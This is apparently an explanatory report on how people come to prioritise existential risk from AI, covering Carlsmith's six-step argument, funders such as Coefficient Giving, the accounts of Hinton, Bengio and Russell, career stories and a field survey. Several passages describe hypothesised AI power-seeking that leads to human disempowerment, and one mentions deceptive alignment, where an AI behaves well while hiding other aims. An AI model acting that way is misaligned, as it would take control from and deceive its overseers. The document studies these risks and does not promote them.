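# How people come to prioritise existential risk from AI: routes, persuasion and the evidence

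## What counts as prioritising AI existential risk

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022 and a few thousand by 2025. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

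To prioritise existential risk from AI is to put it above other problems in what one believes matters, gives money to or works on. Someone may do one of these without the others, so a claim that a book or a course "works" means little unless we know which one it refers to. A person's route to prioritising the risk is the sequence of contacts, texts, events and experiences that led them to do so, which may include a book, a friend, a student group, a course or seeing AI systems improve.

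### What people come to believe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), calling a risk existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed sudden ways this could happen, roughly from most to least likely, in his view. Badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) came fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and someone turns it off. In his example, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

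Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that it is not completely clear what the term means and surveys several possible definitions. The 2023 statement mentions only extinction, while 80,000 Hours also counts a future in which humans survive but AI systems hold permanent control. A person can find one of these outcomes plausible and the other silly, so a pollster who asks only about extinction will miss some of the people who fear the loss of control.

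In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith sets out his "core argument" in six steps, all of which would happen by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power, since power helps with almost any objective. Fifth, this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each assuming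 the earlier ones hold, gives an overall estimate. Carlsmith's was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

Critics have disputed most of these steps. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the one about seeking power. He argues that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that an agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Much of the disagreement is about what training will produce. 80,000 Hours grants that AI systems with guaranteed respect for humanity and a strong aversion to harm might never come into conflict with people, but it worries that developers do not know how to give a system such attitudes reliably. Thorstad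 thinks the moral understanding of current language models is a reason to expect better.

### Hearing, believing, ranking, acting

Hearing about the risk is the smallest of the four changes. Someone who can say what the worry is has made this change, even if they think the worry is nonsense.

People differ in how likely they think the risk is, and the word "likely" is too imprecise to show this. A usable estimate gives the probability of existential catastrophe from AI over a stated period and under stated conditions. 80,000 Hours reports that when Carlsmith asked a group of researchers to review his report, their estimates for 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, though they had all read the same argument.

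Ranking the risk above other problems requires comparing it with them, and the six steps include no such comparison. To make it, the 80,000 Hours profile adds a separate claim that work on the problem is neglected and tractable, meaning that few people do it and that more work would help. This claim could be false even if every claim about AI were true. How likely someone thinks a catastrophe is therefore doesn't determine how they rank the risk. 80,000 Hours considers even a 1% chance of human extinction worth taking very seriously, so a person can think catastrophe very unlikely and still put it first. Another person may put the chance at 30%, conclude that nobody can do anything about it, and give to malaria charities.

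Acting means giving money or changing one's work. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, a short note on Issa Rice's personal wiki, describes its writer's unease about the many rationalists who "believe in AI safety" but do nothing about it. One of them might be a programmer at a bank who heard of the risk years ago, finds the argument convincing and agrees that no problem matters more, yet stays at the bank. She might say that AI safety is not her comparative advantage because others would be better at it, or that the problem looks impossible, and either reason might be correct. The writer, who has no name for whatever moves people from belief to action, reports lacking it in 2016 and having it by 2019.

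If the programmer does resign, she might give the same answers to a questionnaire about her beliefs the week before and the week after. Something other than an argument may have moved her. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for bringing people into the field, guesses in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that programmes and events make a career change feel like a real possibility to people who had previously engaged with the subject in an "abstract or detached way". She thinks this is especially true of events held in person and among people at a similar career stage. She says that she is generalising from anecdotes, and she has a stake in the claim because she funds such events.

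Not everyone goes through the four in order, either. Someone might take a job at a safety organisation because the work is interesting and only later come to think the problem is urgent.

### The communities and the funder

A large share of these routes involve two overlapping networks, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community grew around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and its members discussed AI existential risk early. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, which in practice has meant work on global health, farm animals and risks to humanity's future. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) also describes EA as a social and ideological movement that values empiricism and impartiality.

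Jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make it harder to count who is acting on the risk. Leaders of all three companies signed the 2023 statement, and according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, both OpenAI and Anthropic began partly on effective altruist principles. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's laboratory together, although Anthropic's leaders Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement. Someone may take a laboratory job to make AI safer or for unrelated reasons, and some people who fear AI most would consider taking one counterproductive.

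Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In its announcement of the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first support for AI safety to 2015 and gives three criteria for choosing between causes: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much could be achieved with more money). In this field, ranking causes means comparing them on these criteria. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the recruitment and training of people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on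 track to commit more than $1 billion this year.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, $409 million, which matches the sum of two funds in Coefficient Giving's public database. The next largest funder in Manifund's list, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. Jack Lewars (2026) writes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. That is about right for 2025, with Longview as an exception, but it looks less accurate for 2026, when Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million and Longview to give $200 million.

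Coefficient Giving has paid for many of the routes into the field and also for some of the research on them. Bergal's team there funds field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training them (Coefficient Giving calls it capacity building), and gave away over $150 million in 2025. The same team has run surveys on what brought people into the field. Carlsmith wrote his report as a Coefficient Giving employee, and Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. These ties don't make the findings false, but readers should know about them.

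Donating to reduce AI risk does not by itself show whether a donor ranks that risk first. Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, about a decade ago, and put $30 million into OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. They clearly acted on the risk, but Forbes India reports that the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health.

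### Five terms for weighing the evidence

Attribution means assigning credit for a change of mind or career to particular influences, usually by asking the person later. For example, an organisation might run an eight-week course on AI risk and afterwards ask participants what it did for them. A participant who now works in the field might credit the course.

The organisation wants to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the course. Nobody, including the participant, can observe what would have happened without it. The effect can also be a matter of degree. One person Bergal quotes, who had a career grant and a fellowship, thinks they would "probably" have moved into AI governance anyway, but much more slowly. In that case the effect is some years of work, which a survey question such as "would you have come regardless?"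 will record as no effect.

A selection effect is a pattern that comes from who ended up in the sample. People who apply for a course on AI risk tend to be worried already, so its graduates would be more worried than their neighbours even if the lessons had been useless. (The same trouble arises with experts, since those who will spend hours on the arguments are seldom a random draw.)

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they sense what the questioner hopes to hear. After eight weeks with a friendly teacher, most people can guess what that is. The effect may be stronger when the questioner is a funder. Lewars, who advises donors and has an interest in there being more funders, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. People whose salaries depend on such a grant could tilt their answers to the funder's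 questionnaire slightly in its favour without lying.

Attrition is the loss of participants between the first measurement and the last. If people who find a course boring drop out before the final survey, the average level of concern can rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

### One book, several honest percentages

Every number in this example is invented. A book about AI risk has 100,000 readers. There are 1,000 people in the field, and 200 of them say the book was decisive. Of those 200, 150 would have entered the field anyway, through a friend, a course or another book. That leaves 50 people who are in the field because of the book.

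So 20% of the field name the book when asked what brought them in. That figure measures what people remember and give credit to, and a historian of the field would want it. A funder deciding whether to fund another such book should care more about how many people the field would lack without it, which is 50, or 5% of the field. An author who wants to know how the book affects a stranger who picks it up has to divide the same 50 by the whole readership, which gives 0.05%, or one reader in 2,000.

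The first figure is 400 times the last. Excluding people who would have entered the field anyway accounts for a factor of 4. The other factor of 100 arises because the book has 100 times as many readers as the field has members, so more honest survey answers would not remove it. A book can bring almost none of its readers into a small profession and still be one of the main ways people enter it. Fifty careers might also be good value for what the book cost.

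The 0.05% measures only action. Thousands of other readers may have come to believe in the risk, or to rank it first, without changing jobs, and the book may have put others off the subject for good. The example also depends most on the 150 people who would have come anyway, a number that no real survey contains. Researchers can ask people what their lives would have been like without the book, but the answers are guesses.

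The table sets the main kinds of evidence against the changes that each can show.

| Kind of evidence | Change it can show | Usual trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts by researchers and donors | All four, as the person remembers them | Attribution; those who never acted seldom write one |
| Surveys of people in the field | Acting, with a remembered cause | Selection and demand effects |
| Records of recruitment programmes | Acting: applications, later jobs | Selection effects, attrition |
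| Sales and viewing figures | Hearing, at most | Nothing on what the audience concluded |
| Persuasion tests, in which chance decides who gets a message | Believing, sometimes ranking, soon afterwards | Demand effects; attrition at any follow-up |
| Interviews and debates with experts | Believing | Selection effects |
| Opinion polls repeated over time | Hearing, believing, ranking | No way to tell which influence moved people |

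## Accounts by researchers and donors

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell each spent decades making AI more capable before they became known for warning about it. All three have explained several times how they came to worry. They mention arguments, surprise at particular AI systems, and feelings about family or their own past work, though the mixture differs considerably between them.

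### Three established scientists

Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. For most of his career he did not worry about machines becoming cleverer than people. "I always thought superintelligence was a long way off," he says in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024. He objected to particular uses of AI, especially autonomous weapons, but he told The Spectator in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat".

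In that interview he credits the change to a Google language model called PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. At a conference in May 2023 he gave a different reason. Many copies of one AI model can run on different machines and share whatever each one learns, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only by slow and painful teaching. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he also said these models contain a thousand times as much knowledge as a human, despite having far fewer connections.

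PaLM's ability to explain jokes led Hinton to suspect that digital intelligence might be the better kind, and the point about copies gave him an explanation of why. He needs two further claims to conclude that AI is a threat. He thinks an AI that can set its own subgoals will find that more control helps with almost any goal (the step in Carlsmith's argument that Thorstad disputes). He also thinks that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones, and the only good example he knows is a baby controlling its mother. His surprise at PaLM came first, and it made him take seriously an argument that had been available for decades. He traces the idea to Alan Turing in the early 1950s.

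Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, partly because of his age, and began to warn the public about AI risk. He offered no policy, and told the conference that he wished he had a simple solution to push. In the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows*, he says he expected the Nobel Prize to "make people take me more seriously" on AI risk. Although he spends his interviews talking about that risk, he gave his prize money to other causes. Half his share went to an organisation that trains people in Canada's indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water, and he used the other half to set up a prize for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

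Bengio knew the argument for years before he acted on it. He had read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explains that he understood the case for danger "intellectually" but did not take in what it meant for his own career, and he continued to feel good about his research. At the time he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He expected that it would probably look quite unlike current systems, which made safety measures hard to design, and that society would enjoy plenty of benefits well before any danger arrived. These reasons concerned timing, not whether Russell was right about what would happen once such machines existed.

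When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. In GPT-4, he saw progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build and had argued in his papers would need ingredients that were still missing. As far as he could tell, the improvement had come from more computing power and more or better training, not a new principle. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

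He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He says he read more about AI safety after signing, and only then concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, a point he calls critically important.

Bengio also writes that his grandson, then 20 months old, is very present in his thoughts. The boy was born well before ChatGPT came out, when Bengio was content with his work, so affection for him probably did not start the change, though it may well have made the worry harder to set aside once it existed. Conscience seems to have both strengthened the worry and made him want to escape it. He writes that it is painful to think that one's life's work might be greatly destructive, and he suspects that this pain drives researchers towards comforting arguments. He says he feels this too, writing in *FAQ on Catastrophic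 AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

Russell was thinking about the consequences of advanced AI long before the recent chatbots. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Chace notes in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that its last chapter was already titled "What if we succeed?" in 1994. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances. He described this to the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff recorded the meeting in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). By then he thought the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because progress had sped up and companies could make billions from small improvements.

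Russell's argument concerns objectives. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he compares this with telling a taxi driver to go to the airport. The driver knows not to run over pedestrians to save time, even though the passenger has not mentioned them. A machine given only the stated objective treats whatever the passenger left out as worthless. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that such a machine would ask before acting and would allow people to switch it off.

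Russell's actions are consistent with his having already been persuaded by reasoning. In January 2015 he drafted and was the first to sign an open letter asking researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as powerful, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and in 2023 he signed the same pause letter as Bengio. Rapid advances have made him more pessimistic about whether safety will arrive in time, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, but he had already been worried for many years. He told de Quetteville he was not greatly shocked that his own field might endanger humanity, because he had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

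The three accounts suggest that the systems of 2022 and 2023 changed when people expected powerful AI more than how they reasoned about its risks. Hinton and Bengio already knew roughly what the worry was, but thought it belonged to the distant future until they concluded that powerful AI was closer. If that is right, progress in AI should persuade people who already accept that the argument will apply once powerful systems exist, and do much less to persuade people like Thorstad, who reject a step in it. Three accounts from eminent men are limited evidence, though. Bengio stresses that he and other leading researchers still disagree strongly, even though those colleagues had also seen ChatGPT.

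### Stories that a funder collected

The younger people in the field tell a different sort of story, mostly about other people and hardly at all about AI systems. Asya Bergal's post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) includes nine such stories. Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker whose guess about in-person events came up earlier, asked people whose work she considers high-impact how they had come to it and which influences mattered most. Anthropic's language model Claude summarised eight of the stories, and each summary is followed by the person's own words on what mattered. The ninth person, Neel Nanda, tells his story entirely in his own words.

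Bergal chose the nine and writes that they are "obviously to some extent cherry-picked". Two of them, Max Nadeau and Catherine Brewer, are her colleagues at Coefficient Giving, and three others work at or founded projects that her team has funded. At least three came through Harvard.

Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, in his first week at university. According to Claude's summary, he then studied cognitive science and computer science and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He started research on the side in 2022 with a grant, paused the doctorate, and in early 2023 went through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment (an AI system that behaves well while hiding other aims), and that nobody was building tests for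 it. He founded Apollo Research to build those tests.

When Hobbhahn says in his own words what was most important, he names people who already took AI safety seriously and nudged him towards it, then the grants, then MATS, then acquaintances in the San Francisco Bay Area who told him to give Apollo a try. He does not mention *Superintelligence*, though a reader of the summary alone would probably credit the book with his whole career. The grants settled questions unrelated to AI, such as whether the move was financially responsible. With a grant, he says, "there was no excuse anymore".

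At school, Ryan Kidd read LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel by Yudkowsky, but he did not expect human-level AI any time soon. He came across the idea again around 2020 through effective altruism, while he was helping to run a student group during a physics doctorate in Queensland. By then, his concern about catastrophes had led him from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter. He credits Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* with moving him on to AI. After two research organisations turned him down, he joined the pilot of MATS. During the programme he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve it, and they invited him to join them. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

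Kidd ranks the student group first among his influences because it taught him to compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness and gave him practice at running things. *The Precipice* comes second because it convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it now. Third is Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk that brought him over from Australia and, by his account, put him in a position to act on that view by introducing him to experts and funders. The novel comes fourth.

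Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, also started with the Harry Potter novel, at 14, and got to know the community at a summer programme and at Cambridge. For years he still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". Then an adviser at 80,000 Hours told him he was being too perfectionist, because he could try the work without being sure he wanted to do it for life. The adviser also introduced him to people in the field, including some he already knew but had never got round to asking. The pandemic put him off a master's degree. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three internships. He calls his research in the first "kind of useless", but he came away from the year persuaded that he had realistic job options. Anthropic then made him an offer.

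The other six, in brief:

| Person and present work | First contact | What the person singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Max Nadeau, grantmaker at Coefficient Giving | Decided at school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime; had no idea that anyone worked on it | A small workshop in 2022 ("extremely random"); meeting the AI safety community at Harvard |
| Rachel Weinberg, AI Futures Project; earlier founded The Curve, an event for rival camps on AI | Friends at school who were in effective altruism | Those friends; helping to rescue a conference that had to change venue late |
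| Adam Kaufman, Redwood Research | Thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but not in his lifetime | Harvard's AI safety group; a talk in a hot tub with Redwood's head |
| Gabriel Wu, OpenAI | A copy of *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard | Members of the same group, who kept reminding him to apply for things |
| Catherine Brewer, grantmaker at Coefficient Giving | 80,000 Hours, through a web search about careers | Friends at Oxford who were thinking about AI safety; a summer fellowship in AI governance |
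| Aric Floyd, host of the video channel AI in Context | GiveWell, through a web search for effective charities | Personal approaches from established people; Icecone |

Nadeau and Kaufman believed something close to the central claim before they had met anybody who worked on it, but neither acted on it. Nadeau learned from the community that "there are already people working on this issue". Floyd noticed how much the organisers of Icecone had spent on each person there and took it as a sign that they thought he in particular was worth having. Much of this concerns whether a job exists, whether one is good enough for it and whether the people who do it are pleasant, and has little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

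That agrees with Bergal's guess that events make a career change feel like a real possibility, but it isn't independent support, since she was generalising from conversations like these. The stories are also becoming dated, because many of the nine got involved in 2022 or earlier, and Bergal believes that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly, without going through effective altruism first. Kaufman is the only one whose summary mentions improvements in language models as a reason for growing urgency, but that reason may be much more common among people who joined after ChatGPT.

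The nine differ in how much they think would have happened anyway. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Brewer thinks that knowing the Oxford friends meant taking AI safety seriously "like six months or something" sooner, and adds that this led to the first summer fellowship and so to everything after it. Without them, Brewer might have reached the same place six months later, or might have missed an application deadline and ended up somewhere else.

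### Donors, and a prize for changing a funder's mind

Large donors can pay others to investigate a question before they give. GiveWell, the partner of Good Ventures in the project that became Coefficient Giving, met Russell in 2014 as part of such an inquiry into the social effects of AI. Russell told its staff that there was almost no organised research on the risks. A few years earlier, a panel of the field's main professional association had looked at them and decided that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. He thought the subject most needed a technical framework. He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, followed by a few years to publish a framework and some results, after which government science agencies might fund more work.

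Russell's account must have sounded promising to a funder that looks for neglected and tractable problems, because it described an almost empty field with a cheap next step. GiveWell's staff listed four more people to talk to, including Bostrom. Coefficient Giving dates its first support for AI safety to the following year. The notes contain Russell's opinions but none of GiveWell's, so it is unclear how much he influenced the later decision.

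Wealthy people were also hearing about AI risk in the news, and some were making news by warning about it. In a public lecture summary that Krakovna (2015) quotes in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Russell mentions the "dire warnings" that had recently come from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. These warnings do not show whether Musk or Gates prioritised the risk over his other causes.

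Anthropic employees attracted the most attention of any donors in 2025 and 2026, and Transformer has reported their plans to give away billions. One commenter under Bergal's post expects them to provide a lot more money for AI safety very soon. They may have come to the cause in the opposite order from Tuna and Moskovitz, who had a fortune first and then looked for the best use of it. An engineer who joined Anthropic because AI worried her had the priority before she had the money, and would need persuading, if at all, only about which organisation to fund. A colleague who joined for the pay may still need persuading that AI risk is a priority.

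In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays with "novel considerations that could influence our views on AI timelines and AI risk". *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists six winners, one of them a team of three, and total prizes of $225,000. Open Philanthropy did not report there whether any essay had changed anyone's estimate. It also did not give the judges' probabilities from before and after they read the entries, which would be needed to measure any change.

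Few funders pay their critics, and those that do deserve credit. But the judges of such a contest can reward an essay for being interesting without changing any of their probability estimates. The only outward sign of the essays' influence is what the funder did next, and its commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The essays might have shifted its views about particular dangers or dates, which that total would not show, but they evidently did not persuade it that the problem mattered less than it had thought.

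### People who heard the arguments and stayed put

Bengio is the best-documented unconvinced reader of *Human Compatible*. Between 2019 and the end of 2022 he knew Russell's case and thought it worth someone's attention, but carried on as before. We know this only because he later changed his mind and described those years. His account reflects badly on him, and it's hard to see what he would gain by inventing it. If someone had surveyed the book's readers in 2021, he would have counted as a person whom the book made aware of the risk but did not lead to act on it.

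Most of the testimony about researchers who never changed their minds comes from people who take the risk seriously. Russell gave GiveWell several explanations for his colleagues' lack of interest: they associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials, saw it as an attack on their field, and were busy with near-term problems. These explanations may all be true, but they come from a believer and leave out colleagues who went through the argument carefully and found it weak. Bengio's remarks about the comfort of reassuring arguments leave them out too, though he adds that people on both sides, himself included, should examine why they feel certain.

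Some people within the movement think its own approach has discouraged others from joining. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field what mistakes it had made. Among the most common answers were that it had been too insular, had relied too much on theoretical argument and had put people off with "weird or extreme views". The interviewer chose the interviewees partly because they were senior and easy to find, and does not claim that they represent the field. They had all stayed in the field, so they were describing other people's reasons for keeping away.

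Some people share the worry about AI but decide against research on it. Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research did not interest her, and went into web development before returning as an organiser of events. Floyd left Icecone persuaded that the problem was important but less convinced than before that theoretical research was the way to address it. One commenter under Bergal's post reports meeting "dozens" of people who seem to feel pressed to work on AI whatever their skills or interests, and asks why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should give that up. Another replies that the field needs far more than researchers, and mentions two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that the move can go well, but the first commenter's complaint was about people whom it does not suit.

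### How far to trust the stories

Several people have told the story of Russell's moment on the Paris Metro, and their versions can be compared. On his way to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on headphones, he realised that AI ought to serve experiences like the one he was having. *AI and Uncertainty* places this on a winter evening in 2014. De Quetteville, writing no later than 2021, puts it "nearly 10 years ago", which would be earlier. The discrepancy is small and may be the journalists' doing. It matters more that in both versions the idea that came to him was a remedy, because a brief retelling can make this sound like the moment he first recognised the danger. He had already ended a textbook in 1994 with a chapter called "What if we succeed?" According to TIME, he became preoccupied with that question about a decade before 2023, but the article doesn't mention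 that he had used it as a chapter title almost twenty years earlier.

A profile has room for one turning point, and a scene on a train is more fun to read than twenty years of intermittent concern, so these accounts are selective without anyone lying. Joshua Rothman, who wrote The New Yorker's 2023 profile of Hinton, told Chip Scanlan of Nieman Storyboard that he wanted the piece to reflect Hinton's personality and experiences and hoped to write "a humanist piece". That is a good aim for a profile, but it favours causes that reveal character. Interviewers also do not always push back. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus complains that CBS questioned Hinton softly and with no thought for what a critic might say.

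A person's account can also change with the audience. Bengio's 2023 essay discusses his estimates and his tests of ChatGPT, and mentions his grandson late. His TED talk of April 2025 (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*) opens with his small son learning to read from lettered blocks, which is a sensible way to begin for a general audience. The essay, written within months of the events it describes, gives no support to the idea that fatherhood changed his mind, though someone who had seen only the talk might conclude that it did.

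Hindsight is harder to detect, because a changed belief tends to affect how people remember the old one. Their accounts can be checked against what they said or did at the time. Russell's is well supported, since the chapter title, GiveWell's notes and the 2015 open letter all date from before the subject became respectable and fit what he says now. The evidence for Hinton's is thinner. A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes an interview from before he left Google in which he was "largely dismissive" of apocalyptic scenarios and praised the company's care. A stranger's summary is weak evidence, though it matches Hinton's own statement that he used to ignore the threat. The only evidence for Bergal's nine is what they remembered when she asked.

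These accounts deserve more trust on what happened than on how much it mattered. That Hobbhahn received a particular book in 2015, or that Kidd attended a particular workshop, is easy to remember and in principle easy to check. How much the book or workshop mattered is a judgement made with knowledge of how things turned out. Details that complicate a neat story are worth looking for, since the teller had no need to include them. Examples include Bengio's four years of inaction and Nanda's admission that his first internship produced nothing useful.

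The accounts leave out people who have no such story to tell. Icecone appears in two of the nine accounts and matters a great deal in both, but an unknown number of other people attended it. If most of them enjoyed the week and then took unrelated jobs, Bergal would not have found them, because she collected stories from people who now do work she admires. The same is true of other people whose friends gave them *Superintelligence* in 2015. To find out how common Hobbhahn's reaction was, someone would have to list the people who received the book or the invitation and ask all of them, including those who have forgotten it.

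## Surveys of people in the field

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the funder behind Bergal's nine stories, had already put similar questions to a few hundred people. In the autumn of 2020 Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on grants there, surveyed people who did "longtermist priority work" or were interested in it. The term covered whatever Open Philanthropy's staff thought most important for the far future, which was mostly work on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. The survey's rankings of influences therefore combine respondents who worked on AI with others who did not.

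### Who received an invitation

Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to suggest people whose careers looked especially valuable, and nobody could volunteer. Open Philanthropy's test was whether the adviser would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being magically kept out of the field for ever. The advisers were also meant to choose people they had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since the middle of 2017. Each person also had to know the community well enough not to find a long and rather personal questionnaire odd. Some advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

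Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, or about 90%. This is a very high rate for a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours, although Open Philanthropy paid each respondent $200 or gave it to a charity of their choice. So few people declined that their absence cannot have distorted the results much. The people the advisers never thought of are a bigger problem, because a high response rate doesn't make up for leaving them out.

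The respondents were an unusual group. According to Open Philanthropy, 61% had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Half had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas by the age of 20, and Open Philanthropy estimates that the median year for this was 2015. They then took two to four years to become visible to the advisers. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, estimates that most of the influences they reported took effect between 2015 and 2018. The survey therefore describes how people entered the field when the most capable AI systems were far less impressive than ChatGPT and students worried about AI had few people to talk to who shared their concern.

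### Four ways to count

Rose and Zabel began with an open question, asking respondents to think back to their teens and list anything that had raised their "expected positive impact" above the normal outcome for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. Respondents then picked the four items that had mattered most. Rose and Zabel told them not to worry, when making the list, about whether something else would have had the same effect, and asked about that later. The top-four lists are therefore more like the 20% figure for the invented book in the first section (people who credit it) than the 5% figure (people who would not be in the field without it).

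The influences on someone's "expected positive impact" can also differ from what led them to worry about AI. A researcher who had feared superintelligence since school might reasonably name the supervisor who taught her to run experiments, which wouldn't explain how she came to care about the risk.

The 217 people produced 867 listings. About 38% of these named a specific person, organisation, text or meeting place (online or offline) that Rose could categorise. The rest were things like medical school, a supportive family or a "generally altruistic mindset". Between 45% and 50% of all listings were clearly connected to effective altruism or related communities. That share may be a little high because respondents knew who was asking and why, but they were asked to answer broadly, and roughly half of their listings came from elsewhere.

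The second part showed everyone the same list of 34 organisations, texts and meeting places. Respondents rated how much each had helped or hindered them, and Rose converted the answers into points. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, while the equivalent answers for hindrance earned −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers at most three times. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for an item, it received the average of −1 and 3, which is 1 point. Respondents also chose the three items that had helped them most.

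No influence received more than 10% of the points, and the highest-scoring one received about 40 times as many as the lowest. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered over a hundred times as much as the rest, and the results shifted their view towards smaller differences. The points may understate the differences, because a respondent could give a workshop that transformed their life only ten times as many points as a blog that helped slightly. But the other counts did not show a hundredfold gap either.

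### How the order changes

Open Philanthropy compared four measures. Two came from the open questions: an item's share of the top-four listings and the share of respondents who mentioned it at all. Two came after respondents had seen the list: the item's share of the points and of the top-three choices. Local effective altruism groups, including student groups, came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the open questions, but fourth or seventh after respondents had seen the list. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th to first or second.

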